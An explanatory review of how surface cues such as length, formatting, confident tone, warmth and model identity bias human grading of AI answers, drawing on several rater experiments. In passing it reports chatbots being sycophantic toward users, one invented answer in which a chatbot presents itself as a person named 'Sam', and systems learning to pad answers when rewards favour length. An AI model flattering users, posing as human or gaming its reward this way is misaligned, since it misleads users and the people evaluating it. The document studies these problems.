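# Rater bias in grading AI outputs, and what happens when style, length and persona cues are removed

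## How people grade AI answers, and what counts as a surface cue

In human evaluation of AI answers, people read what a chatbot or similar system has written and judge how good it is. Developers and researchers depend on it because many requests, such as those for advice or a summary, have no answer key that a program could use to grade the reply. The judges, usually called raters or graders, may be volunteers on a website, paid crowdworkers, or professionals in the question's field. Rater bias is the part of their grades that depends on something other than the quality being judged, such as the answer's length, its formatting, how sure or friendly it sounds, or which company's system the rater believes wrote it.

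### Grading formats

In a pairwise preference, a rater reads two answers to the same prompt (the request that a user typed) and picks the better one. Public voting sites such as the Arena leaderboard use this method. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that it is hard to get a large crowd of strangers to follow one marking scheme, and comparisons don't need one. Some exercises let raters declare a tie. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, did not, because they wanted raters to look hard at small differences. Their raters chose among six options, ranging from one answer being "much better" to the other being "much better", or a seventh for pairs in which both answers were too poor to compare.

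An absolute score is a number given to a single answer, commonly from 1 to 5. Unlike a vote between two answers, it can show whether the better one is any good. It also lets researchers study how much ratings of the same answer vary. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), for example, collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers. But absolute scores are coarse. Wang and colleagues point out that a rater can give two answers a 3 for helpfulness and still prefer one of them.

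A rubric rating gives a separate score for each named criterion. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used both of the non-comparative formats. One group of raters gave an overall mark from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. Another group answered ten yes-or-no questions about specific faults, including factual error, harmful content, refusal of a reasonable request, and acting as if the system were a person. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) combined a rubric with comparison. People compared two systems on four criteria (reasoning, communication style, smoothness of interaction, and trust and safety) and then named an overall winner.

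The choice of grading format depends partly on what a rater can manage. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes comparison as the simpler mental task. A rubric takes more work, but unlike a single vote or number, it records which criterion an answer failed.

### What the grades are for

The most visible use of human grades is the leaderboard, a public ranking of AI systems, but developers also use them in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model to predict human grades, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn high predicted grades. Wang and colleagues distinguish two designs. A regression reward model learns from scores and predicts the number a rater would give. A Bradley–Terry reward model learns from pairs of answers, and training widens the gap between its outputs for the chosen and rejected answers. In either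 design, the reward model learns whatever the raters consistently favoured. If they favoured bold type, training rewards the chatbot for using more of it, so the grading error affects the chatbot's answers as well as its ranking.

Grades can also affect whether a developer releases a system, for instance through the share of answers that raters marked as harmful. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says that evidence from a related kind of study, trials that give some people access to an AI system and withhold it from others, directly informs deployment decisions and safety thresholds.

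### From votes to a ranking: the Bradley–Terry model

Ten thousand votes between pairs of systems do not yet make a ranking. The usual way to get one is a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every system one number, its strength, and ties the strengths of two systems, a and b, to the chance that the first wins a comparison:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

When the strengths a and b are equal, the probability is one half, and it rises towards 1 as a − b grows. If system A beats system B in two votes out of three, the odds are 2 to 1, and a − b is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. If B beats a third system, C, by the same margin, then a − c is about 1.39, and the formula gives A an 80% chance of beating C, even if no rater compared them directly. Real votes never fit this neatly, so the analyst looks for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable.

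Only the gaps between strengths matter, so adding the same amount to every strength changes no prediction. Leaderboards use this freedom to make the numbers easier to read. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), a study of votes on a French government site, sets the average system at 1000 and stretches the scale so that a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. On that scale, the gap between A and B in the example is about 120 points. The basic formula doesn't account for ties. Zilinskas and colleagues drop them, while Petrova and colleagues use an extended version that gives ties their own probability.

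The formula also leaves out raters' reasons. A vote for A raises its strength, a, by the same amount whether the rater caught a mistake in B or liked A's headings. A Bradley–Terry strength therefore measures how often people choose a system, and treating it as a measure of answer quality requires further argument.

### Length, style, persona and source identity

A surface cue is a feature of an answer that can change while the answer's claims and advice stay the same. An invented example makes this concrete. A user writes that the power was off for six hours, that the freezer is full and has stayed shut, and asks whether the food is still safe. Here is a plain answer of 26 words:

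> Yes. A full freezer keeps food frozen for about 48 hours if nobody opens it. You can refreeze anything that still has ice crystals in it.

Length is the amount of text, which researchers count in words or in tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The next version makes the same claims in 72 words:

> Yes, the food in your freezer is still safe after a six-hour power cut. A full freezer keeps food frozen for about 48 hours if nobody opens it. You can refreeze anything that still has ice crystals.

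Style covers formatting and manner of wording: headings, lists, bold type, technical vocabulary, confidence of tone. This version is back to 26 words:

> **Verdict: definitely safe**
>
> - **Thermal retention:** a full, unopened freezer keeps its contents frozen for **about 48 hours**.
> - **Refreezing:** permissible for any item with residual ice crystals.

Persona is the character that an answer presents, through warmth, flattery, humour, a name, or speaking as a person would:

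> Great question, and well done for keeping that door shut! I'm Sam, and you're fine: a full freezer keeps food frozen for about 48 hours if nobody opens it. You can refreeze anything that still has ice crystals in it. Crisis averted!

Source identity is which model, company or human produced the answer. A label can change the apparent source without changing the text, as when the plain answer is marked "from a food-safety inspector" and then "from a free chatbot". Raters can also guess the source when there is no label. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI test in which professionals compare AI-made work with work by a human expert, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) removed labels and cleaned the file names but left style and content alone. They warn that experts may still have recognised some systems, such as Grok, which occasionally referred to itself by name.

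These categories overlap somewhat. Petrova and colleagues, for example, group tone and personality with language and level of detail, so they treat what counts as persona here as part of communication style. Confidence is the hardest cue to classify. "Definitely safe" and "probably safe" differ in wording, but they also convey different levels of risk, and where the facts are uncertain the difference is one of content. Flattery can also be a matter of style or of content. Sam's praise for the closed door does the user no harm. If the user had put thawed chicken back in the freezer and been praised for it, the answer would be sycophantic, meaning that it sacrifices accuracy or the user's interests in order to flatter or agree, and changing the tone alone would not fix it.

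Cues also tend to occur together, so researchers who want to measure one cue's effect on grades write a counterfactual pair, two versions of one answer that differ, as nearly as possible, only in that cue. The plain and long freezer answers nearly form such a pair, but the plain answer and Sam's differ in both warmth and length. Sam's is 16 words longer, so a rater who prefers it may like the warmth or just the extra text.

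### When a cue is a bias and when it is not

Educational testing has terms for this problem. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick calls the quality that a score should reflect the "construct", and consistent differences in scores that come from anything else "construct-irrelevant variance". His example is a history or science test with needlessly hard reading, on which poor readers score lower than their knowledge of the subject deserves. Averaging many raters' scores removes the effect of one rater's slip, but not a consistent bias such as a taste that most raters share.

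Some cues fit this description exactly. The 46 extra words in the long freezer answer add no new information and do not make the advice easier to use. A rater who scores that answer higher for accuracy is showing bias, as is one who trusts the plain answer more because of a randomly attached inspector's label. *Principles and Guidelines* lists scores raised by superficial fluency or verbosity among the threats to AI studies.

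Other cues are part of the quality itself. A numbered list can make the steps of a repair easier to follow, and a reader who prefers it has noticed a real advantage. Whether that advantage should count depends on what the grade is for. Messick notes that skill in communicating mathematical ideas is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Similarly, layout should not affect a grade for whether an answer's medical facts are right. It should carry some weight in *GDPval*, which compares professional products such as slide decks and spreadsheets, and Patwardhan and colleagues include structure, style and format among the reasons an expert may prefer one. Showing that a grade is valid for one of these purposes does not show that it is valid for the other. *Position* (2025), a paper on measuring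 generative AI systems, states the general rule that validity must be checked again in each new context.

Some cues accompany quality without producing it. Longer answers may, on average, contain more correct information, so a careful rater who prefers the more informative answer will often vote for the longer one, even if length itself doesn't influence the vote. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) gives the example of working through a reasoning problem step by step, which makes an answer longer and may also make it better. Arena, the organisation behind that leaderboard, raises the same possibility for positive wording. A correlation between length and votes is therefore weak evidence of bias on its own.

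A cue that goes along with quality can still mislead raters, though. Hosking and colleagues argue that raters look for shortcuts, and that fluent or complex language is easier to take in than a factual claim is to check. A rater who judges completeness by length will be right when longer answers are more complete, but not when a system pads its answers, which it learns to do if its training rewards length. We cannot tell from the votes alone whether raters read the answers or took the shortcut. The freezer pair would help to settle this, because its longer answer adds no information.

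### Blinding and statistical control

The two main kinds of remedy are blinding and statistical control. Blinding withholds a cue from raters before they grade. An organiser can hide the name of the system, show every answer in the same plain text, or have an editor rewrite all of them in one neutral tone. With statistical control, raters grade the answers as written. The analyst then measures the length or formatting of each answer, estimates how strongly the votes correlated with those features, and subtracts that part from each system's estimated strength.

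Removing a cue before rating can give a different result from correcting for it afterwards. Suppose one answer contains more correct information than its rival and also more bold type. If the organiser strips the bold, the rater can still read and reward the information. If the analyst leaves the bold in and corrects for it later, some of the credit for the information may go to the bold type, because the two appeared together. Zilinskas and colleagues similarly warn that correcting for length can remove credit for completeness. Li and colleagues concede that choosing which features to correct for is partly a matter of interpretation.

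When editors flatten an answer's tone to blind raters to its style, they may drop a caveat or change a claim without noticing, and they cannot hide its length without cutting or padding it. Blinding is also hard to undo, because a grade given to the stripped text does not show how the same rater would have graded the original. Statistical control keeps the original votes, so an organiser can publish the ranking with and without the correction. But it works on averages over many votes, so it cannot identify which votes were decided by a heading.

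When layout or tone is part of the quality being graded, both remedies make the grade less accurate. Messick calls this fault construct underrepresentation, meaning that the measure leaves out something it should include. Removing cues always involves a trade-off between Messick's two faults.

Any remedy should be judged by two tests. First, it should make the grades more accurate, which means closer to a judgement that the organiser has good independent reason to trust, such as an expert's check of the facts. A change in the ranking doesn't show that accuracy has improved, and neither does closer agreement among raters, since they can agree on the wrong answer. Second, it should preserve evidence of unsafe behaviour. Some of what makes an answer unsafe lies in its manner, including false certainty, flattery that steers the user, and a machine passing for a human being. Hosking and colleagues'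 list of faults covers the last of these, though they class it as exceeding the scope of a chatbot, separate from harm, and a rater can only mark it if the text still shows it. Removing the persona from the freezer answer leaves the rater just as able to check the 48-hour figure, but hides the fact that the chatbot introduced itself as Sam.

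## Measuring how length, formatting and confident wording move human grades

To find out whether raters prefer an answer because it is longer, a researcher needs counterfactual pairs like the plain and the long freezer answer. A usable measurement takes at least a hundred pairs and several raters for each, because any one rater may have an odd taste or misread a sentence. The hardest part is producing pairs that differ only in length.

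### Making the pairs

Comparing the average grades of existing long and short answers is easier than rewriting answers, but the difference can include the effects of other features, as Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) explain in *RATE*. Suppose the gloomy answers in a collection happen to have more typos than the cheerful ones. The difference in average grade then includes the effect of the typos, and it can be large even if the grader doesn't react to mood. *RATE* studies reward models, but the problem is the same with human graders.

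A researcher can have a language model write the missing versions by giving it an answer and telling it to make the text longer and change nothing else. In practice, the model changes other things too. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that Reber and colleagues used, nearly always corrected typos, whatever edit they asked for. If the model also smoothed over a clumsy phrase while lengthening the freezer answer, raters might choose the longer version for its smoother wording rather than its length.

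The RATE method (the name stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) deals with this by rewriting twice. The model first lengthens the original answer, then shortens its own longer version. Raters never see the original. If y is the original and Re(y, long) is the lengthened rewrite, they compare:

altered version = Re(y, long)

base version = Re(Re(y, long), short)

Both texts have now passed through the rewriter, so its spelling corrections and usual phrasing appear in both and should cancel out in the comparison. When graders give scores, the effect of length is the average of score(altered) − score(base) over all the answers. When they vote, it is how far the altered version's share of the votes is from one half.

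Reber and colleagues tested the double-rewrite method on film reviews, adding typos only to those that began with a vowel. The opening letter itself should not affect a review's score. A reward model gave one of the misspelt reviews −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also fixed the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would wrongly suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points. GPT-4o then rewrote the text again to restore the vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave the correct effect of zero. Across all the reviews, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the single-rewrite estimate and the simple difference in averages both moved further from zero as the typos increased.

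The method assumes that the rewriter makes the same kinds of unwanted change in both directions, and that the grader's reactions to those changes and to the cue add together without interacting. Typo correction fits the first assumption well, but length may not, because a model may add a claim or qualification when lengthening a text and drop one when shortening it. Double rewriting cannot cancel the effect of a claim that appears only in the longer text, so someone still has to read each pair to check that both versions make the same claims. Reber and colleagues accept that judging the quality of a rewrite is subjective. They tested the method only on reward models and a sentiment classifier, so its success with human raters is an inference.

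Showing some raters the original answer beside its double rewrite, which should have the same length and layout, can reveal leftover traces of the rewriter. If the raters consistently prefer one, the rewriter has changed something they care about. When the researchers ran the equivalent check on a reward model, its scores shifted. Cost is rarely an obstacle, since they rewrote 25,000 film reviews twice for about $60.

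### From votes to a percentage

Raters should see the two versions in random order, chosen separately for each rater. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), a study mostly about AI judges, includes a small human check that shows why. Three people each compared 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, which adds headings, bullets and bold type. One volunteer picked "Response 1" every time. Because the order was random, those picks split almost evenly, 14 for markdown and 16 for prose, and Soumik discarded them. If markdown had always come first, all 30 would have gone to markdown, and including them would have raised its share from the other two raters' 57% to 71%.

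The 57% comes from the other two people, Soumik and a second volunteer. Between them they gave 60 verdicts, 34 of them for markdown. The usual approximate formula for a 95% confidence interval, where p is the share and n the number of votes, is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 57% of 60 votes, this gives a margin of about 13 percentage points, or a range from 44% to 70%. Raters with no preference between markdown and prose could easily produce this result, and so could raters who choose markdown more than twice as often as prose.

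Soumik reports the same margin but concludes that the study's AI judges are biased, because four of the five chose markdown in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it in 97%, too far from the two humans' rate to be chance. Llama 3.3-70B chose it in 73%, but 30 pairs are too few to establish that its rate differs from theirs.

Even the range of 44% to 70% is too narrow to describe people in general, because the formula assumes that 60 people cast the 60 votes, when only two did. One chose markdown 19 times out of 30 and the other 15 times, and they agreed on 53% of the pairs, about as often as if both had chosen at random. Perhaps neither had a preference, or perhaps each had firm preferences that differed from the other's. Asking both to judge the same pairs again a week later would have helped to separate these possibilities, since people with firm preferences tend to repeat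 their choices. Cutting the margin of error to five percentage points takes nearly 400 votes, which should come from many raters and many prompts.

Many researchers collect three votes per pair and record only the majority verdict. That reduces the effect of careless votes, but it also makes preferences look stronger. If each rater independently has a 61% chance of preferring the shorter version, a majority of three will prefer it 66% of the time. If each has an 80% chance, the majority figure is about 90%. Two studies are comparable only if both count votes or both count majorities. A researcher who keeps every vote should calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole pairs, because three votes on one pair carry less information than one vote on each of three pairs.

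### What people chose when one feature changed

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of experiment on five features: length, structure (mainly list formatting), jargon, sycophancy, and vagueness (making many general claims instead of a few specific ones). GPT-4o wrote the answers and did both RATE rewrites. The prompts for length, structure and jargon were one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy prompts had to express an opinion the answer could agree with, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The vagueness prompts asked about research on language technology.

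People judged 100 pairs for each feature. Each pair received three judgements, with ties allowed, and the majority decided. For four of the features, the researchers recruited 300 participants per study through Prolific, a website that supplies people for surveys and experiments. All had passed the site's assessment for AI work, and they had to justify each choice in writing. The vagueness questions needed specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers judged those pairs. They knew what the study was looking for, so the vagueness result deserves less weight.

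| Feature increased by the rewrite | Pairs with a clear majority | People chose the altered version | Agreement among raters | For comparison: AI reward models chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 89 | 33.7% | 71.9% | 60.1% |
| Structure | 95 | about 90% | 80.7% | 89.5% |
| Jargon | 91 | 20.9% | 77.3% | 47.5% |
| Sycophancy | 85 | about 50% | 74.1% | less often than people |
| Vagueness | 98 | much less often than the AI models | 85.7% | about 61% |

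The human percentages match a preference for the padded response in 30 of 89 pairs and for the jargon-heavy response in 19 of 91. The 95% intervals are about 25% to 44% for padding and 14% to 30% for jargon. Both are entirely below 50%, so people disliked the padding and disliked the jargon more. Flattery made no clear difference in these one-question exchanges.

The result for length is not very decisive, though. Although raters leaned against the padded answers overall, they often disagreed about which version in a pair was better. The agreement score in the table counts a unanimous pair as 1 and a two-to-one pair as two thirds, so three people choosing between the two answers at random would score 75%, or about 71% if they also picked "tie" a third of the time. The scores for length and sycophancy are no higher than that.

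Structure had by far the largest effect. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the human share as equal to the reward models' share, which was 89.5%. Soumik's markdown check found only 57%, and sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Majority voting explains some of it, because a majority share of 90% corresponds to roughly 80% of individual votes. The rest may come from the prompts, the raters or the rewrites.

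The second structure rewrite should make the answer less structured, but the instruction printed for it in the appendix is to remove text "meant to be agreeable to the user", which is word for word the instruction for removing sycophancy. This may be only a copying error in the appendix. But if the researchers used that instruction, the base version could have kept its lists, and the 90% would measure something other than a preference for structure. The released pairs are worth checking before relying on the figure.

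Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how much more of a feature one answer had than the other, and correlated that difference with people's choices. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average correlation across the five features was −0.12, a weak lean against them. This average is not much use to someone running a grading exercise, because it combines the large effect of structure, which people strongly favoured, with the effects of features they disliked. It could therefore be misread as showing that surface cues hardly matter.

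### Who picked the structured answers in the training data

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* gives a second figure on structure, which seems to come from ordinary human voting. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from their reward models' training data. They report that when only one answer was structured, human annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. The equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%.

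The pairs come from a collection that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Skywork-Reward*, which lists who or what labelled each part. A reward model called ArmoRM labelled 59,539 of the 81,973 pairs (73%). It scored five answers to each prompt, and the highest-scoring answer became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. GPT-4 labelled another 8,504 pairs, and the remaining 13,930 are listed as labelled by humans.

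For 6,709 of those pairs, which came from the safety data set WildGuardMix, Liu and colleagues set the preference by a rule. The refusal won if the prompt was harmful, and the answer that complied won if it was harmless. People picked the winner in only the remaining 7,221 pairs, about 9% of the collection, by rating how helpful each answer was.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used a later version of the dataset, with about 77,000 pairs. Liu and colleagues had removed some of ArmoRM's pairs from it because their prompts overlapped with a test set, but the proportions hardly change. If the 2,500 pairs were a random sample, only about 235 of them record a human judgement of helpfulness. The 65.5% therefore mostly reflects ArmoRM's labels and isn't good evidence of what people like, so the case that people favour lists has to rest on the experiment. The figure doesn't isolate the effect of layout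 on ArmoRM's labels either, because half of the pairs ArmoRM labelled are mathematics problems, where a step-by-step layout may go together with correct working.

### Why longer answers win votes and padded answers lose them

Longer answers tend to do better in ordinary ratings and votes. In 2023, Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with word count until the answers became repetitive. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the longer version lost about two times out of three, but the same raters could produce both results.

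The most likely explanation is that when a chatbot writes a longer answer without being told to, the extra words often carry information that raters want. A rewriter told only to add words gives raters more to read without adding such information.

The rewriter can also make the prose worse. In one sample pair, the original says plainly that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version says that people who exercise "may experience enhanced cardiovascular system functionality", recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol. The two versions differ in vocabulary, certainty and content as well as length, and a rater who rejects the longer one may be objecting to any of these. Double rewriting cannot cancel this kind of change.

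The effect of adding length also depends on how long the answer already is. Bharadwaj and colleagues had asked GPT-4o to answer as helpfully as it could, so the base answers were probably not short. If raters like more detail up to a point and then tire of it, as the 2023 ratings suggest, lengthening an answer that is already full enough will lose votes, though lengthening a one-line answer might gain them.

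Raters can easily spot padding when comparing two versions of the same answer, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature made it more noticeable. In an ordinary vote, the two answers differ in almost everything, so a hurried rater has more reason to treat length as a sign of thoroughness. The Prolific raters also had to write a justification for each choice. Volunteers on a voting site may rely more on length than they did, and this experiment can't rule that out.

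Reber and colleagues found that for reward models, too, length had a much larger effect in simple comparisons of existing answers than in double rewriting. They suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly a product of the simpler method.

Adding a third version of each answer would help to separate the explanations for human raters' grades. Raters would see a short version, a padded one, and one with additional useful information. Soumik tried something close to this on AI judges. One set of pairs matched an answer with a version that a model had expanded to nearly three times its length without adding substance. The other matched a complete answer with a copy cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges preferred the complete answer, at rates from 88% to 100%, but they disagreed on the padded pairs. Llama 3.3-70B favoured the longer text by 44 percentage points,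 while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter one by 12. If human raters followed Claude's pattern, they would be rewarding information, and length would predict their votes without causing them.

Until someone runs that comparison on people, an organiser should use the evidence that fits the specific concern. The experiment is the better guide to whether a developer could gain votes by padding answers, and it suggests they could not, at least when raters are attentive and see both versions. It does not show that the long answers at the top of a leaderboard got there unfairly.

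### Confident wording and missed errors

Confident wording is harder to isolate by rewriting answers, because changing "may" to "will" also changes the claim. Hosking and colleagues instead had five chatbots, including Llama 2 13B Chat and two Cohere models, write new answers in different tones. The prompts asked for a summary of a news article, a product description or instructions for a practical task.

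Each tone came from an instruction to the chatbot that the raters never saw. One was to answer cautiously and with uncertainty, as if the chatbot did not know the topic. Another was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Two others changed the complexity of the language, one to short words suitable for a child and the other to an expert's technical terms. A baseline set had no such instruction. In all there were 1,500 answers and 7,200 annotations, including quality checks.

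As in the rest of the study, separate groups of crowdworkers gave the overall scores and marked the errors. A third group rated how assertive and complex each answer sounded. These ratings confirmed that the hidden instructions had worked, although answers in simple language also sounded less assertive.

A change of tone can change the number of real errors as well as the number that raters notice. The researchers therefore checked 300 of the answers themselves for each type of error and used their findings as the reference. They left refusals out of the main comparison because the cautious instruction had raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each group found an error. "Inconsistency" means that the answer misrepresented information in the prompt.

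| Hidden instruction | Factual error: crowdworkers | Factual error: researchers | Inconsistency: crowdworkers | Inconsistency: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Crowdworkers missed many errors in every condition, but most of all in the assertive answers, where they marked about one factual error for every eleven that the researchers found. In the cautious answers, they marked more than one for every two. Ranking the answers for accuracy by the crowd's marks would have put the assertive ones first, the baseline second and the cautious ones last, while the researchers' own check gave the reverse order.

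The size of this effect is uncertain. The researchers' percentages match small counts, such as 14 of 57 assertive answers with factual errors and 6 of 48 cautious ones. The gap between researchers and crowdworkers was about 17 points wider for assertive answers than for cautious ones, with a rough 95% interval of 2 to 32 points. The researchers' annotations are also an imperfect reference, because Hosking and colleagues knew their hypothesis and could recognize the tone of the answers. They acknowledge that their annotations are not strictly unbiased. The true effect is smaller if they looked harder for mistakes in assertive answers, and larger if the confident wording misled them too.

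The cautious and assertive answers also aren't counterfactual pairs. The cautious ones tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims that could be wrong. That probably explains why the researchers found fewer errors in them, but not why the crowdworkers found more.

Answers that sounded more assertive or more complex also tended to get higher overall quality scores, with correlations of 0.68 for assertiveness and 0.53 for complexity. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations don't show which caused which, because raters might think an answer sounds assured because it is good. The hidden instructions are better evidence, and they suggest a smaller effect. Asking for more assertive or more complex language raised the average score only slightly, while the cautious answers got the lowest scores of all. Raters seem to have penalized hesitation more than they rewarded extra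 confidence.

For complexity, as for length, the correlation in ordinary ratings and the effect of deliberately changing one answer go in different directions. The 2023 raters tended to favor complex answers, but people in the experiment chose the jargon-filled version only 20.9% of the time. The people in the experiment could compare it with a plain version of the same answer, while the 2023 raters saw answers from two different chatbots. The researchers had found fewer factual errors in the complex answers than in the simple ones, so raters who liked the complex answers may have been responding partly to better content.

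Asking about each criterion separately makes raters think about accuracy, but it didn't stop confident wording from misleading the error-marking group in the tone experiment. An earlier experiment in the same paper, with 900 answers and 4,440 annotations, suggests why. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that the same chatbot had written for a different prompt. These were irrelevant, but there was no reason for their facts to be worse, and raters had instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters still marked more factual errors in them. A poor first impression seems to have affected every item on the checklist.

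In that experiment, factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt lowered the overall score much less than refusing a reasonable request, which had the largest effect. The checklist did alter overall scores to some extent, since people who had just marked errors gave scores that followed those errors more closely than people who had never seen the list.

Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, reached a similar conclusion using machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. They compared the judgements of crowdworkers, experts and AI judges. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. This result depends on how serious each flaw was, since a slightly wrong date may matter less than an answer too short to be useful. Wu and Aji then replaced the single overall judgement with a separate one for each dimension of quality.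 This significantly improved the AI judges' evaluations, especially of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowdworkers'.

The chatbots in the 2023 study are long out of date, so its error rates are a poor guide to current systems. Readers' habits have probably changed more slowly, but people now have years of experience with chatbots that sound confident and are sometimes wrong, and they may have become more suspicious. An organiser can test how much tone affects their own raters by taking answers with one known factual error and writing a cautious and an assertive version of each, with the error stated just as definitely in both. Different raters then grade each version, and the difference in how often they catch the error measures the effect of tone. The test also needs some answers without errors, because otherwise a rater who marks everything as wrong would get a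 perfect score.

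## Warmth, flattery and model identity: their effect on grades and how to hide them

Raters also respond to who seems to be speaking. That impression comes partly from the persona in the text, as when Sam congratulates the user on keeping the freezer shut, and partly from a label or a guess about who wrote the answer. An organiser can remove a label without changing the text. Persona is harder to isolate because friendly answers often also agree with the user, and agreeing or disagreeing is part of what an answer claims.

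### Approval and friendly tone

Early research on sycophancy measured agreement with explicit claims, such as "Nice is the capital of France". In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots that approve of what the user has done. They took four dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a quarrel. In all four, the commenters had blamed the person asking, but GPT-4o had not.

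In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain how they made the replies. The sycophantic reply was GPT-4o's own, from a model version older than the 2025 update that drew public complaints about flattery. GPT-4o then rewrote that reply to reach the opposite verdict, using the commenters' arguments but keeping its own style. It also rewrote both replies in the tone of a close friend, with phrases such as "I'm here for you". Each dilemma therefore had four replies, which let the researchers separate the effect of approval from that of friendliness.

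They ran three experiments. In the tone experiment, each participant imagined being the person in the dilemma and read one of the four replies. In the label experiment, they used only the plain-toned replies and told participants either that the text came from a person or that it came from an AI. In the live-chat experiment, participants talked to GPT-4o for eight turns about a real quarrel of their own, while hidden instructions made it treat their conduct either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table gives the estimated effect of approval in points on a seven-point scale, with 95% intervals for the quality rating.

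| Experiment | People | What each person rated | Effect on quality rating | Effect on feeling "in the right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 804 | One written reply | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +2.07 |
| Label | 801 | One written reply | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +1.55 |
| Live chat | 800 | An eight-turn conversation | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) | +1.03 |

Approval raised the quality rating every time, though by much less than it raised people's belief that they had been in the right. In the live chats the increase was 9%, so the disapproving chatbot still averaged about 5 out of 7. The width of the interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points for individual ratings. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a random rating of the approving chatbot would be higher than a random rating of the disapproving one about 59% of the time. In a Bradley–Terry ranking, that is a gap of about 60 points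 on the scale where 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

Friendliness had much less effect than approval. Writing in the tone of a close friend had no significant effect on the quality rating or on how far people felt in the right. After correction for multiple testing, friendliness mattered only for moral trust (belief in the adviser's integrity), where approval and friendliness together had a smaller effect than their separate effects would suggest. With only about 200 people per version, the experiment could have missed an effect of a third of a point on quality. Still, the verdict clearly affected the grades, and neutralising the tone of every reply would have left most of the bias in place.

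Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments lacked a neutral condition, which they left out because people often read replies meant to be neutral as approval. The experiments compare "you were right" with "you were wrong", so they cannot show whether raters reward approval or punish criticism. In the live chats, the disapproving chatbot condemned whatever the user described, so it was no more candid than the approving one. Only the Reddit dilemmas have an outside judgement of which reply was closer to the truth, and that judgement comes from one American-leaning forum.

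Participants called the approving chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving one. People who see only one reply apparently can't tell that it is flattering them, so adding an objectivity item to a rubric may not help.

### How much agreement raters want

In the last of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. The reported test statistic implies that the other two got 25% and 20%. The order of the conversations made no detectable difference.

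The reasons people gave are more useful to an organiser than the percentages. Those who chose the sycophantic AI were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI more often said that it gave the most objective advice. When people compared all three AIs side by side, at least some could see the difference in objectivity that Cheng and colleagues' participants missed, and most still chose the sycophantic one. A form that asks only for an overall winner mixes ease of conversation with usefulness. Separate questions might distinguish the two, although in earlier experiments raters' general impressions tended to affect their answers to every item on a checklist.

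In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), more flattery did not always earn better grades. People held discussions averaging 3.4 exchanges with one of four chatbots: an objective persona, a mildly sycophantic one, a strongly sycophantic one, or a baseline. They rated the objective persona significantly lower on respect than any of the others, at 3.66 against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. But the baseline had the highest average satisfaction (4.41, against 3.76 for the objective persona) and trust (4.26 against 3.73). Raters seem to have penalised the objective manner more than they rewarded extra flattery, much as the crowdworkers in the previous section penalised hesitation more than they rewarded confidence.

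A baseline chatbot isn't necessarily neutral, though, and may already agree with users about as much as raters like. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 widely used models and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In Reddit cases where commenters had blamed the poster, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

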